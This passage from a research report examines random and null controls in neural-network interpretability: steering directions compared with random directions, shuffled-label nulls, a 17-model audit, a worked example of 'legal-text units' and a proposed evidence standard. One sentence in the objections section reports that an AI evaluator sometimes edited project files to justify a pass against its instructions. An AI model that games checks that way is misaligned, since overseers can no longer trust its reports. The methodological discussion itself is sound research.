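where h′ is the activation from the other input and P is a projection onto a few fixed directions. The researcher can choose those directions, but not a separate result for each pair of inputs. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

This makes a high IIA informative again, but only about the narrower claim that the variable lies along a few directions and that changing it there changes the output as the algorithm predicts. If the network stores the variable non-linearly, a linear map can miss it. Sutter and colleagues therefore see a dilemma similar to the one with probes, where a simple probe may miss information and a flexible one may compute the answer itself. They know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

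Testing on new names partly addresses this problem. In the main IOI experiment, training and test sentences differed but could contain the same names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, even flexible maps failed on the random network, evidently because they had learned something about particular names that did not carry over to others. On the trained 410-million-parameter model, a flexible map still gave perfect alignment and a linear one did reasonably well.

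Linear maps need a random-network baseline too. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which alignment methods scored above chance on random models. In their own experiments, the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task themselves. Restricting the map also does not make the explanation unique. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to units without training a map, and more than one algorithm still reached a perfect IIA.

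## Steering directions compared with random directions

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. For example, a direction seems to represent Paris if adding it makes a language model write about Paris. Researchers compare steering directions with random ones because adding a large vector in almost any direction changes the output somehow. The result of this comparison depends heavily on how they choose the random directions.

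### From a difference of means to a push

To find a direction for Paris, a researcher runs sentences about Paris and neutral sentences through the network and averages one layer's activations over each set. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activation for Paris − mean activation for neutral text.

Many studies compute the steering direction v from matched pairs of texts, such as two opposite answers to the same question, by averaging the differences in a layer's activations within pairs. While the network processes a new prompt, the researcher adds αv to that layer's activation h, where α sets the strength.

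Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for an everyday story and added a Paris vector to its activations. Without the vector, the model wrote about a woman who drinks coffee and looks at her garden. With a vector 0.2 times as long as the activation, she looked out at a Paris street and the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35 times, the text became repetitions of "Parisian" and "Paris France".

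Large pushes have this effect partly because most transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each component uses them. As α grows, the rescaled version of h + αv approaches a rescaled copy of v, and the information in h disappears. This happens whether or not v means anything. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), adding a random vector to GPT-2-XL's activations had no obvious effect on its writing when the vector was as long as one that steers toward angry rather than calm text, but a random vector ten times as long changed the writing noticeably.

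*Many Are My Names* (2026) compared SAE latents with random directions of similar strength in three layers. Between 15% and 31% of the random directions had a broadly consistent effect on the text, compared with 74–79% of the latents.

### Why the lengths must match

Suppose a model has 4,096 numbers per activation, and we measure its preference for "Paris" over "Tokyo". For small pushes, adding a vector u changes this score by about

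g · u = ‖g‖ ‖u‖ cos θ,

where g is the score's gradient and θ is the angle between g and u. Let g have length 1. The cosine between g and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 1/64.

Now suppose the Paris vector is really a random direction of length 32. It typically changes the score by 32/64, or 0.5. Random controls of length 1 typically change it by 1/64, or about 0.016, so the Paris vector looks 32 times as strong. Controls of length 32 would also change the score by about 0.5, and the advantage would disappear. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) warns that failing to match lengths can also make one steering vector look better than another.

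A single random direction is not enough either. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from social events in stories. The one random direction it tested lowered the frequency of these events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The steering direction still had much larger effects, both when increasing and when decreasing social events, of between 18 and 34 points relative to the random direction.

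Averaging over many random directions can hide large individual effects. Each direction is as likely as its opposite, so if opposite pushes have opposite effects, the average is close to zero. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the average for each of three kinds of control was near zero. This is good evidence that steering works overall, but to judge any one combination, the researcher needs to compare its effect with the spread of the controls. Raj used 20 controls of each kind, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21.

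Results were weaker for free text in the same study. Raj steered models towards and away from making things up, and the average score for making things up rose by about the same amount in both cases, as it would if steering caused a general disturbance.

The random controls also need the same search as the steering direction. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) gave models worked examples in English and a question in another language, then added the difference between the mean activations for that language and for English to the model's activations. On maths problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.0% to 65.9%, compared with 62.4% for random vectors of equal length.

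On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Kirtane and Huang ran the same search over layers, strengths and positions for random vectors as for language vectors. On Llama, random vectors gained 2.0 points and language vectors gained 2.9. On two Qwen models, random vectors gained 0.5 and 0.6 points, compared with 0.7 and 1.9 for language vectors. Even the language vectors' small remaining advantage is hard to interpret, because the random vectors had length 1 instead of matching the language vectors' length.

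### When equal length is not enough

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a network very differently. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure the disturbance by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the push, a measure of how much the probabilities have changed. For a small push of length c in direction v, it is approximately

½ c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.8, a push of length 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.1. If it is 0.008, the same push gives only 0.001, and the researcher needs a push ten times as long to reach 0.1. Luo and colleagues therefore choose each vector's length to give the same divergence on unrelated prompts.

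Random directions that match the covariance of the activations are a stricter control than isotropic ones, which are equally likely to point any way. Later layers have learned to respond to the directions in which activations vary a lot, and isotropic directions mostly miss these. Isotropic controls of the same length as the steering vector are enough to show that an effect is due to more than the vector's length, but showing that its direction matters more than others the network commonly uses requires controls that also match the covariance.

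Activations can be far from isotropic. In one model studied in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), pairs of random text activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.75. Much of this similarity comes from a component that all activations share. Subtracting one mean activation from another cancels that component, so a control for a steering direction has to match the variation around the mean.

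A better random baseline can greatly change the result of a comparison. Gurnee found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction altered the model's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in an isotropic random direction, and called this behaviour pathological. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead took as its baseline the difference between two random vectors with the covariance of real activations. The reconstruction errors then had roughly the same effect as the baseline, although the match varied between layers.

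SAE latent directions always changed the predictions more than isotropic random directions did, but they had a larger effect than covariance-matched random directions only for some SAEs, mainly the sparser ones.

Lee and Heimersheim corrected another apparent advantage of real activations over random ones. Moving an activation towards a second real activation had seemed to affect GPT-2 more than moving it towards a covariance-matched random one. But both moves also subtract part of the original activation, which itself has a large effect. When they instead moved the activation along the difference between two other activations, real or random, the gap almost vanished.

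### Shuffled labels can leave the direction intact

A researcher can also build null directions by shuffling the examples' labels. For paired texts, this means randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This method uses the same texts and procedure, but the resulting null direction can still point along the original steering direction.

Suppose 100 pairs all have the same difference vector, of length 1. Their average also has length 1, but if each difference's sign is randomized, the average typically has a length of about 0.1. Rescaling this average to length 1 gives either the original direction or its opposite, so the rescaled null is a poor comparison when the examples agree best.

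Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen3-14B. Their steering direction made the model less likely to agree with a user's mistaken claims and raised its score by 4.23. At equal KL divergence, isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, so about a quarter of the effect did not depend on a particular direction. None of 320 isotropic directions matched the steering direction's effect, nor did any of 320 directions drawn from the eight main axes of variation. Four of 320 sign-shuffled directions had a larger effect, so the steering direction failed the study's strict 1% threshold. But all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the steering direction. Failing against near-copies is weak evidence that a direction is generic, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities.

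As a positive control, they tested directions for switching from English to French, which beat all three kinds of null in both Qwen and DeepSeek. For this test, however, they used exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16. Balancing the signs this way cancels whatever the pairs have in common. But balanced signs, like balanced permutations of patients and controls, do not form a mathematical group, so the usual guarantee for permutation tests does not apply. The French results are therefore less certain than they appear from the p-values.

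Beating random directions also does not show what a direction represents. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The standardized effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels and about zero when the researchers reversed them. With answers written out directly, it was 5.49. The vectors evidently carried some of the intended meaning, but probably also a preference for particular answer labels, and the two effects cancelled out when the labels were reversed.

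### An audit of 17 models

The Paris example comes from an August 2026 audit in which Wu and colleagues tested 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They followed four rules:

1. Select directions, units and settings on one part of the data and score them on another.
2. Scale each push to the size of the activation, by adding c‖h‖d, where d has length 1.
3. Test for the specific concept. The Paris direction must raise the score for Paris words relative to Tokyo words, the Tokyo direction must lower it, and random directions must do neither.
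4. Compare scores with a null distribution and report confidence intervals.

They first steered five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without these rules. They used the raw difference of means at one fixed strength and layer, and measured the effect by the probability of the first target token. The effect grew steadily with model size, but this doesn't show that steerability emerges with size, because the models were steered by different amounts relative to their activations. The raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no regular relation to model size.

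With the four rules and 24 concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues attribute the original trend to the combination of raw units, first-token scoring and a fixed setting. Their breakdown suggests that the scoring mattered a great deal, because the interval included zero (−0.02 to 0.62) when they used concept-specific scores but kept raw units and a fixed setting.

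The evidence against growth is weaker than these intervals suggest, because they come from resampling concepts rather than models. Testing for an effect of model size requires treating each model as one observation, and there were only five. A regression on the five models' average effects gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to 4.3. The audit shows that the apparent growth was unreliable, but it can't settle whether steerability changes with size.

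The concept-specific effect remained significantly above zero at every model size, with averages ranging from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini. The audit used only five random directions, but the Tokyo direction is a stronger control because it comes from real activations and has the same length. The main doubt is that the Paris direction may promote certain words more than a concept, since many of the sentences used to create it contained the word "Paris" and the score counted words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel". Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the names out of the sentences.

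### Number units and language lesions

The audit's other results also depended on how the researchers selected units. In prompts such as "The number is 17", some units respond more strongly as the number grows, while others respond most strongly to a particular number. Ranking units by their linear correlation with the number found only the first kind. A unit that peaks near 20, in the middle of a range from 1 to 40, has almost no linear correlation with the number.

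Ranking units by the fit of a quadratic curve revealed peaked units in every model. They made up 13–43% of the 30 best-fitting units in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but at most 10% in the Qwen models. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the peaked units' responses to digits and to spelled-out numbers correlated at 0.59–0.70. For random units the correlations were 0.30–0.51, so only part of this agreement is specific to the peaked units.

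For the language test, Wu and colleagues ranked units by activation times gradient, which estimates a unit's influence on the prediction. They then set the most important units for Chinese or English to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. Zeroing the Chinese units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English units harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

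Wu and colleagues then ranked units in nine models by how much more active the units were in one language than in another. With this ranking, each kind of lesion had the expected effect in seven of the nine models. The asymmetry therefore disappeared, although they describe this as a reversal.

They regard a linear map of the world as their most consistent finding, because a probe could read city coordinates from all 17 models. But they compared the probe's results only with a shuffled-label baseline, and static word vectors also contain much of this information.

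### Erasing a hint

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied both shuffled-label and covariance-matched nulls to the harder question of whether a model explaining an answer uses the information that caused it. The models received multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that an expert had chosen option B. In the three main models, the hint raised the share of answers naming the hinted option by 64–68 percentage points. The models then had to explain why they had chosen that option.

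Eftekharizadeh fitted directions for the difference in activations between two hints, such as B and C. On new questions, these directions accounted for 94–97% of that difference. The experiment either erased the activations' component along a direction or replaced it with its value under the other hint, rather than adding the direction to the activations. The score was the resulting shift in the model's prediction for the explanation's first word, as a percentage of the shift caused by actually changing the hint.

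The two nulls test different explanations for an effect:

- The covariance-matched null is a random direction with the same pattern of variation as the activations. It tests whether any typical direction would do.
- The shuffled-label null randomly relabels the options in each training question and refits the direction. It tests whether the fitting procedure would give the same effect without the correct labels.

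The real direction passed only if its effect differed from zero and the null reproduced less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The null's effect also had to be at most 10% as large as the effect of changing the hint.

| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% | −0.02% | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001% | 0.01% | Replacing had a detectable but negligible effect; failed |
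| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | 0.00% | Erasing beat the covariance-matched null; shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% | 0.05% | Replacing passed against both nulls |

The choice of null matters for Llama-3.2-3B, where a study using only the covariance-matched null could have reported a specific effect. The shuffled-label direction is still a weighted sum of real differences between hints, so erasing it may remove some information about the hint, as with Luo and colleagues' near-copies. The shuffled-label result therefore counts against an effect specific to the two options tested, but it is not evidence that the model ignores the hint.

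Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later, was the only model to pass, but its edits were also much larger along the real direction than along the control directions. Edit sizes differed even though all the directions had length 1, because replacing a component changes the activation only by the difference between its old and new values. The edits along the shuffled-label directions were 36–39% as large as those along the real one, and the edits along the covariance-matched directions were about 8% as large. The shuffled-label directions produced 16–23% of the real effect. If effects are proportional to edit size, equal edits would raise that to about 42–65%, and the model would probably no longer pass.

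Two other kinds of evidence failed their controls in Qwen3-1.7B. A search for a few components responsible for the hint's effect on the explanation found components that did not stand out enough from random ones. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage moved the prediction by 0.194 of the effect of changing the hint. Copying them from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189, so nearly all the movement came from inserting foreign activations. After Eftekharizadeh corrected a misalignment of word positions, the difference between the two hints' effects was still indistinguishable from zero.

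## A proposed standard of evidence

Brain-imaging researchers could track their progress because surveys counted how many papers corrected for multiple tests. As of December 2026, no published survey appears to show how many interpretability papers report randomized controls, corrections for multiple tests or results from several seeds. Two small audits give some idea of current practice, but both were designed to measure other things.

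### What the audits found

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions behind their causal language. For example, a claim about a circuit may depend on the assumption that patching it does not activate a dormant backup. Six papers discussed some of their assumptions, but none had a section on them. None included what Lin and Liu counted as a falsifiability test, although three examined how sensitive their results were. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, so these counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Their second audit, of 30 papers, also found no section on assumptions, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether the main text had one.

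*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI evaluator that reruns a project's code and compares the results with the written report. The paper applies it to 30 interpretability projects, ten by people and 20 by AI agents. When the evaluator compared claims with evidence, the most common failure was a missing test of statistical significance. In one agent's project, ablating the proposed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation, which contradicted the claim that the circuit was important.

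More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but that figure overstates how bad practice is. A project counted as failing if it failed any of 11 checks in any of the evaluator's three runs, and one of those checks was for redundant code. The sample is also weak evidence about published research, since two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents.

Other recent work describes the same gap without measuring it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could still make. *Understanding AI from the Inside* criticizes papers for showing carefully selected examples and says they may omit negative results and failures.

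### Published recommendations

In 2020, Morcos and Leavitt recommended that researchers test falsifiable hypotheses, be more skeptical of a picture the more intuitively appealing it is, quantify their results, and check that explanations meant for people help them. They also showed how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to falsify. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is specific enough to test, but finding some means little without a baseline. "Ablating them should reduce accuracy" is better because it predicts the result of an intervention.

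The strongest ablation tests compare the predictions of two explanations. If the network relies on single units, for example, ablating units selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to each unit's selectivity. If it relies more on directions that span several units, removing those directions should reduce accuracy more than ablating single units does.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, recommends a fuller report. Researchers should state which behaviour they are explaining and on which inputs, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. They should also report the remaining error, the uncertainty across seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and the results from explicit null models. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

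The paper gives a good reason for asking for so much evidence. A finding can fail in four ways: the estimate may be noisy, the best available explanation may fit badly, several explanations may fit equally well, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about. Standard statistics deals with noise, and null networks catch many cases where the measurement doesn't match the claim. Choosing between explanations that fit equally well usually takes more targeted interventions.

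*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the kind of evidence they need, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. If activations predict when a chatbot refuses a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, the researcher may say so for the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. Saying that a particular harmful answer would have been a refusal under a different activation requires still stronger evidence. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) similarly ask researchers to state whether a study's main claim concerns what a network can do, what algorithm it follows or which parts carry out that algorithm.

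Heap and colleagues call for routine randomized baselines in SAE research. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list tests on random models, scrambled labels and shuffled weights among their basic checks. They also want a public platform where researchers can post replications and criticisms at any time. Their main example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right. They warn against treating any guideline as a definitive checklist, because a study can pass every item and still be wrong.

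### Five strengths of claim

The standard in the table specifies a null model, a correction, held-out data, a replication and an effect size for each strength of claim, which none of these works does in full. It is original to this report and combines their recommendations with the experimental evidence. No research body has adopted it.

| Claim | Null model | Correction for the search | Held-out data | Replication | Effect size to report |
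|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present: a probe can read the information | Shuffled labels, with related examples kept together | Best layer from every shuffle | New examples from other sources | A second dataset | Gain over a classifier that sees only the input |
| Learned: training made it readable | Re-randomized or weight-shuffled networks | Same search in every null network | New examples from other sources | Several training runs, or a claim limited to one model | Raw gain over the null networks, and Z |
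| Localized: these units or latents carry it | Null networks, plus random rotations for units; SAEs trained on null networks for latents | Highest-scoring unit or latent from every null run | Examples that played no part in the selection | New SAE seeds for latents; new training runs for general claims | Selectivity on held-out data, and share of activity outside the category |
| Used: the network relies on them | Matched units or directions, with edits of equal size | Same search over layers and strengths for the controls | Prompts that played no part in the selection | A second kind of intervention | Extra damage to the target task, relative to matched controls |
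| Explained: this mechanism produces the behaviour and its rivals do not | Interventions for which the rivals predict different results | Equal tuning for every rival | Interventions chosen in advance | Another team or another model | Share of outcomes that each rival predicts correctly |

A claim in the table can be true even when an earlier one is false. An untrained network that happens to compute a logic gate uses its units without having learned anything, and a network can rely on units that have no clear preference. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for each claim they make. If they write that "the model learned a circuit that recognizes legal text", they are making all five claims and need evidence for all of them.

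The right correction for multiple comparisons depends on how the researcher will use the result. A researcher who names individual units should control the family-wise error rate. For a list of several hundred latents, controlling the false discovery rate is enough, provided the researcher reports how many false entries to expect.

A failed test doesn't refute a claim. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a positive result counts only if it beats its control, while a negative result shows only that the claim is "not established", because the network may use the information by a route that the experiment didn't test.

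### What carries over from brain imaging

Most of these rules have a precedent in brain imaging. Taking the highest score from each null run is how permutation tests correct for multiple comparisons. Measuring units on examples not used to select them is the remedy for circular analysis. Null networks that keep the scale of the weights follow the same logic as spin tests. Measuring the share of activity outside the category comes from Poldrack's criticism of reverse inference. The emphasis on replication comes from the failure of small studies of brain and behaviour to replicate.

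The rules on learning and use go beyond what brain-imaging researchers could require of each other. Imaging researchers can't shuffle the connections in a volunteer's brain, or switch off chosen neurons and then quickly restore them. For null data they used scans of resting brains, and they argued about whether those were really null. Interpretability researchers can make both kinds of change in software, so they have less excuse for stopping at a correlation.

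Networks also differ from brains in that the same input produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding, so low reliability on repetition is rarely a problem. Large numbers of examples are easy to obtain, so even a tiny difference can be highly statistically significant. Every row of the table therefore includes an effect size.

The analogy with brain imaging is weakest for replication. An imaging study of 30 people samples 30 brains, but a large language model has often been trained only once. A study of that one model resembles a neurologist's report on a single patient. It can be careful and informative, but its conclusion should name the model. Early checkpoints don't solve the problem because they belong to the same training run. Models from other developers are more independent, but if the finding doesn't recur in them, differences in data or design could be the reason.

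### Fifty units for legal text

In an invented example, a researcher reports that "this model has 50 units specialized for legal text". The model has 24 layers of 2,048 units, or 49,152 in total. The researcher took one passage from each of 20 court rulings and 20 news articles, and counted every unit whose average activation was at least 1.5 standard deviations higher on the rulings.

Multiple testing doesn't explain the count. With 20 passages of each kind, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations gives a t-statistic of 4.7, and if no unit really distinguished rulings from news, fewer than one would pass on average. But the selection favoured units whose differences were inflated by noise. On 500 new rulings and 500 new articles, the average difference falls from 1.7 to 1.1 standard deviations, and only 31 of the 50 units reach 1.0, the minimum the researcher had set in advance for new data.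 The drop can be much larger in practice. In a representative model, Wu and colleagues found that the selectivity of the most concept-selective units fell from about 6 to about 2 on held-out data.

News is also a poor comparison because rulings are more formal than news. The researcher adds 500 passages each from company reports, academic papers and government guidance, and scores each unit by its smallest advantage over the four categories. Nineteen units still score at least 1.0. The researcher can now say that 19 units respond more to rulings than to four other kinds of text, but not that training produced the difference.

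To test that, the researcher repeats every step, including the original search, in 99 weight-shuffled networks that keep the trained embeddings. An average of 6 units pass per shuffled network, with a standard deviation of 2.5 and a maximum of 13. The trained model's 19 units give p = 1/100 and Z = 5.2. Training evidently increased the number of such units by about 13, but the researcher can't tell from the count which of the 19 would have appeared anyway.

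To correct for searching over many units, the researcher records the highest unit score in each of the 99 null networks. The fifth-highest of these scores is 1.4, so any unit in the trained model that scores above 1.4 has a corrected p-value of at most 5/100. Seven units score above 1.4, and they also pass the same test against 99 random rotations of the trained model's activations, so they stand out from arbitrary directions in their layers.

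"Specialized" is still too strong. Suppose that 2% of the text the model normally reads is legal, and that a typical one of the seven units is strongly active on 35% of legal passages and 3% of others. The share of its strong activity that falls on legal text is then

(0.02 × 0.35) / (0.02 × 0.35 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.19.

About four times out of five, strong activity in the unit means that the passage is *not* legal.

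The researcher next replaces the seven units' activations with their averages while the model reads new text. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rises by 0.030 on legal text and 0.008 on other text, a difference of 0.022. The controls are 99 sets of seven other units from the same layers, matched for the average and spread of their activations and for how much removing them raises the loss on ordinary text. Their average difference is 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.006, and one set reaches 0.022. This gives p = 2/100 and Z = 3.0. These results are reasonable evidence that the model uses the seven units more for legal text than for other text.

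The units might track legal subject matter, or they might just respond to words such as "court" and "motion". To test this, the researcher writes 100 passages that use these words in other senses, as in tennis and debating, and 100 that give legal advice in everyday language. The units are strongly active on 30% of the tennis and debating passages but on only 4% of the legal advice, close to their usual rate of 3%, so they evidently respond to vocabulary. The researcher still doesn't know how they help the model predict legal text, so the claim is not yet an explanation.

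The final wording could be: "In this model, seven units respond to legal vocabulary more selectively than the best unit in at least 95 of 99 weight-shuffled networks. Removing them worsens the model's predictions on legal text more than removing similar units does, but most of their strong activity occurs on other text. We have not tested another training run." This claim is narrower than the original but more useful to anyone who wants to build on it.

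### Objections to requiring controls

The most common practical objection is the amount of computation required, but this depends on the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that probes, unit searches and similar analyses don't require retraining the network, and that rotating activations or shuffling labels takes a forward pass or less. The legal-text search uses about 2,500 passages. If each has 500 tokens, running them through 99 null networks means processing about 125 million tokens. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about two and a half hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. A model 100 times as large would need about ten days of processor time, and organizations that can train such a model have the resources for this. *The Signs Were Always There* reran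 its whole feature search on random models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, but only once for each, so its p-values could not have been below 1/2.

The objection is stronger for SAEs, because each null network needs its own SAE. Training nineteen null SAEs takes 19 times as much compute as training the original. A sensible compromise is to run the full comparison on a smaller model, train only a few null SAEs for the large one, and report the smallest p-value that so few can produce. If any control would take too much compute, the researcher can still publish a weaker claim.

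Testing findings also takes researchers' time, but AI is reducing the amount needed. Bai and colleagues report that human experts spent an average of 2.2 hours checking a project, while their AI evaluator usually took less than half an hour on agent-made projects and about an hour on human-written ones. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a test in which three AI systems received the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had to design and run their own experiments. Such systems need supervision. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this.

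A second worry is that strict rules would stifle exploration. Much of the field's progress has come from people exploring networks without a hypothesis, and Lan and colleagues think this freedom was good for a young field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework for the same reason. The standard proposed here limits what researchers may claim, but they can still look for and publish whatever they like. An exploratory paper can report 50 interesting units, as long as it calls them candidates and sets aside some data for a later test.

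Even exploration benefits from a quick control, because people find patterns easily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on sentences that strongly activated single units or random directions in BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Inspecting a few random directions alongside the unit of interest takes minutes and could save months of work on a false lead.

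Researchers can also meet a requirement for controls by choosing one that is easy to beat. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models towards or away from declining to answer. An appendix compares the effect with that of isotropic random directions, using a single generation run. The study concludes that the effect comes from the direction's specific orientation, but an isotropic control rules out only the size of the perturbation as an explanation. Even a covariance-matched control can be too easy to beat, as Eftekharizadeh's shuffled-label test on Llama-3.2-3B showed.

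No rule can guarantee that a null is hard enough, but some practices help. Researchers should name the rival explanation that each null represents and show that this rival could have produced the original result, as Kumar and Najan require for weight readers. They should also list any properties the null fails to match, such as the size of the edits. A null can also be too hard, for example when a shuffled-label direction is nearly a copy of the original. Reporting results against several nulls, chosen before the test, makes it easier to see when one is too easy or too hard.

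The most fundamental objection comes from pragmatic interpretability, the view that researchers should judge a method by whether it improves some measurable outcome and worry less about whether it reveals the true mechanism. This is right for claims about a tool, such as a probe used only as a detector, but the tool still needs a baseline, such as a simple text classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of the pragmatic view but notes that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce spurious findings if it has no null to compare against.

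A finding's usefulness today is weak evidence that it will be useful under new conditions. Joshi and colleagues cite accurate probes whose directions fail to steer a model reliably, and circuits that work on the test set but fail on different data. Someone who relies on a refusal direction to block new kinds of attack needs to know why it works. The more the intended use differs from the test, the more causal evidence researchers should therefore provide.

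### Preregistration and its limits

A researcher could have made many of the choices in the legal-text example, such as the limit of 1.0 and the four comparison categories, after seeing the results. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publish a dated plan before the analysis. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts the practice to machine learning. The researcher records the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines before training any model, then registers again before opening the test data.

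Their example is a study that predicted how widely social media posts would spread. Predictions of whether a post would get at least ten re-posts were close to 100% accurate, because few posts got that many. Predictions of the number of re-posts, from the same data, explained only about 35% of the variance. A researcher who tried both could report only the first result. The same could happen with a probe for a rare property, which can be highly accurate just because the property is usually absent.

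Interpretability studies can adopt much of this without a formal registry. Eftekharizadeh used separate sets of questions for developing methods, settling the remaining choices and testing. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer for each intervention before measuring any intervention's effect, and analysed each test set once. The paper reports two methods that failed during development, so readers can see how much searching came before the final test.

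Preregistering a plan can't strengthen a weak null, and it may commit the researcher to a measure that turns out to be poor. It also fixes only one of the possible analyses. The 70 teams that analysed the same brain scans could each have preregistered a different method and still disagreed. Hofman and colleagues add that preregistration discourages choices that depend on the data but doesn't necessarily eliminate them.

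Registration is also easier to abuse in interpretability than in medicine. A clinical trial can't produce results before patients enrol, but anyone can download an open model, run the experiment in an afternoon and then register the result as a prediction. Researchers could avoid this by registering predictions about a model before its developer releases it, or by asking another team to choose the test passages and keep them secret until the plan is public.
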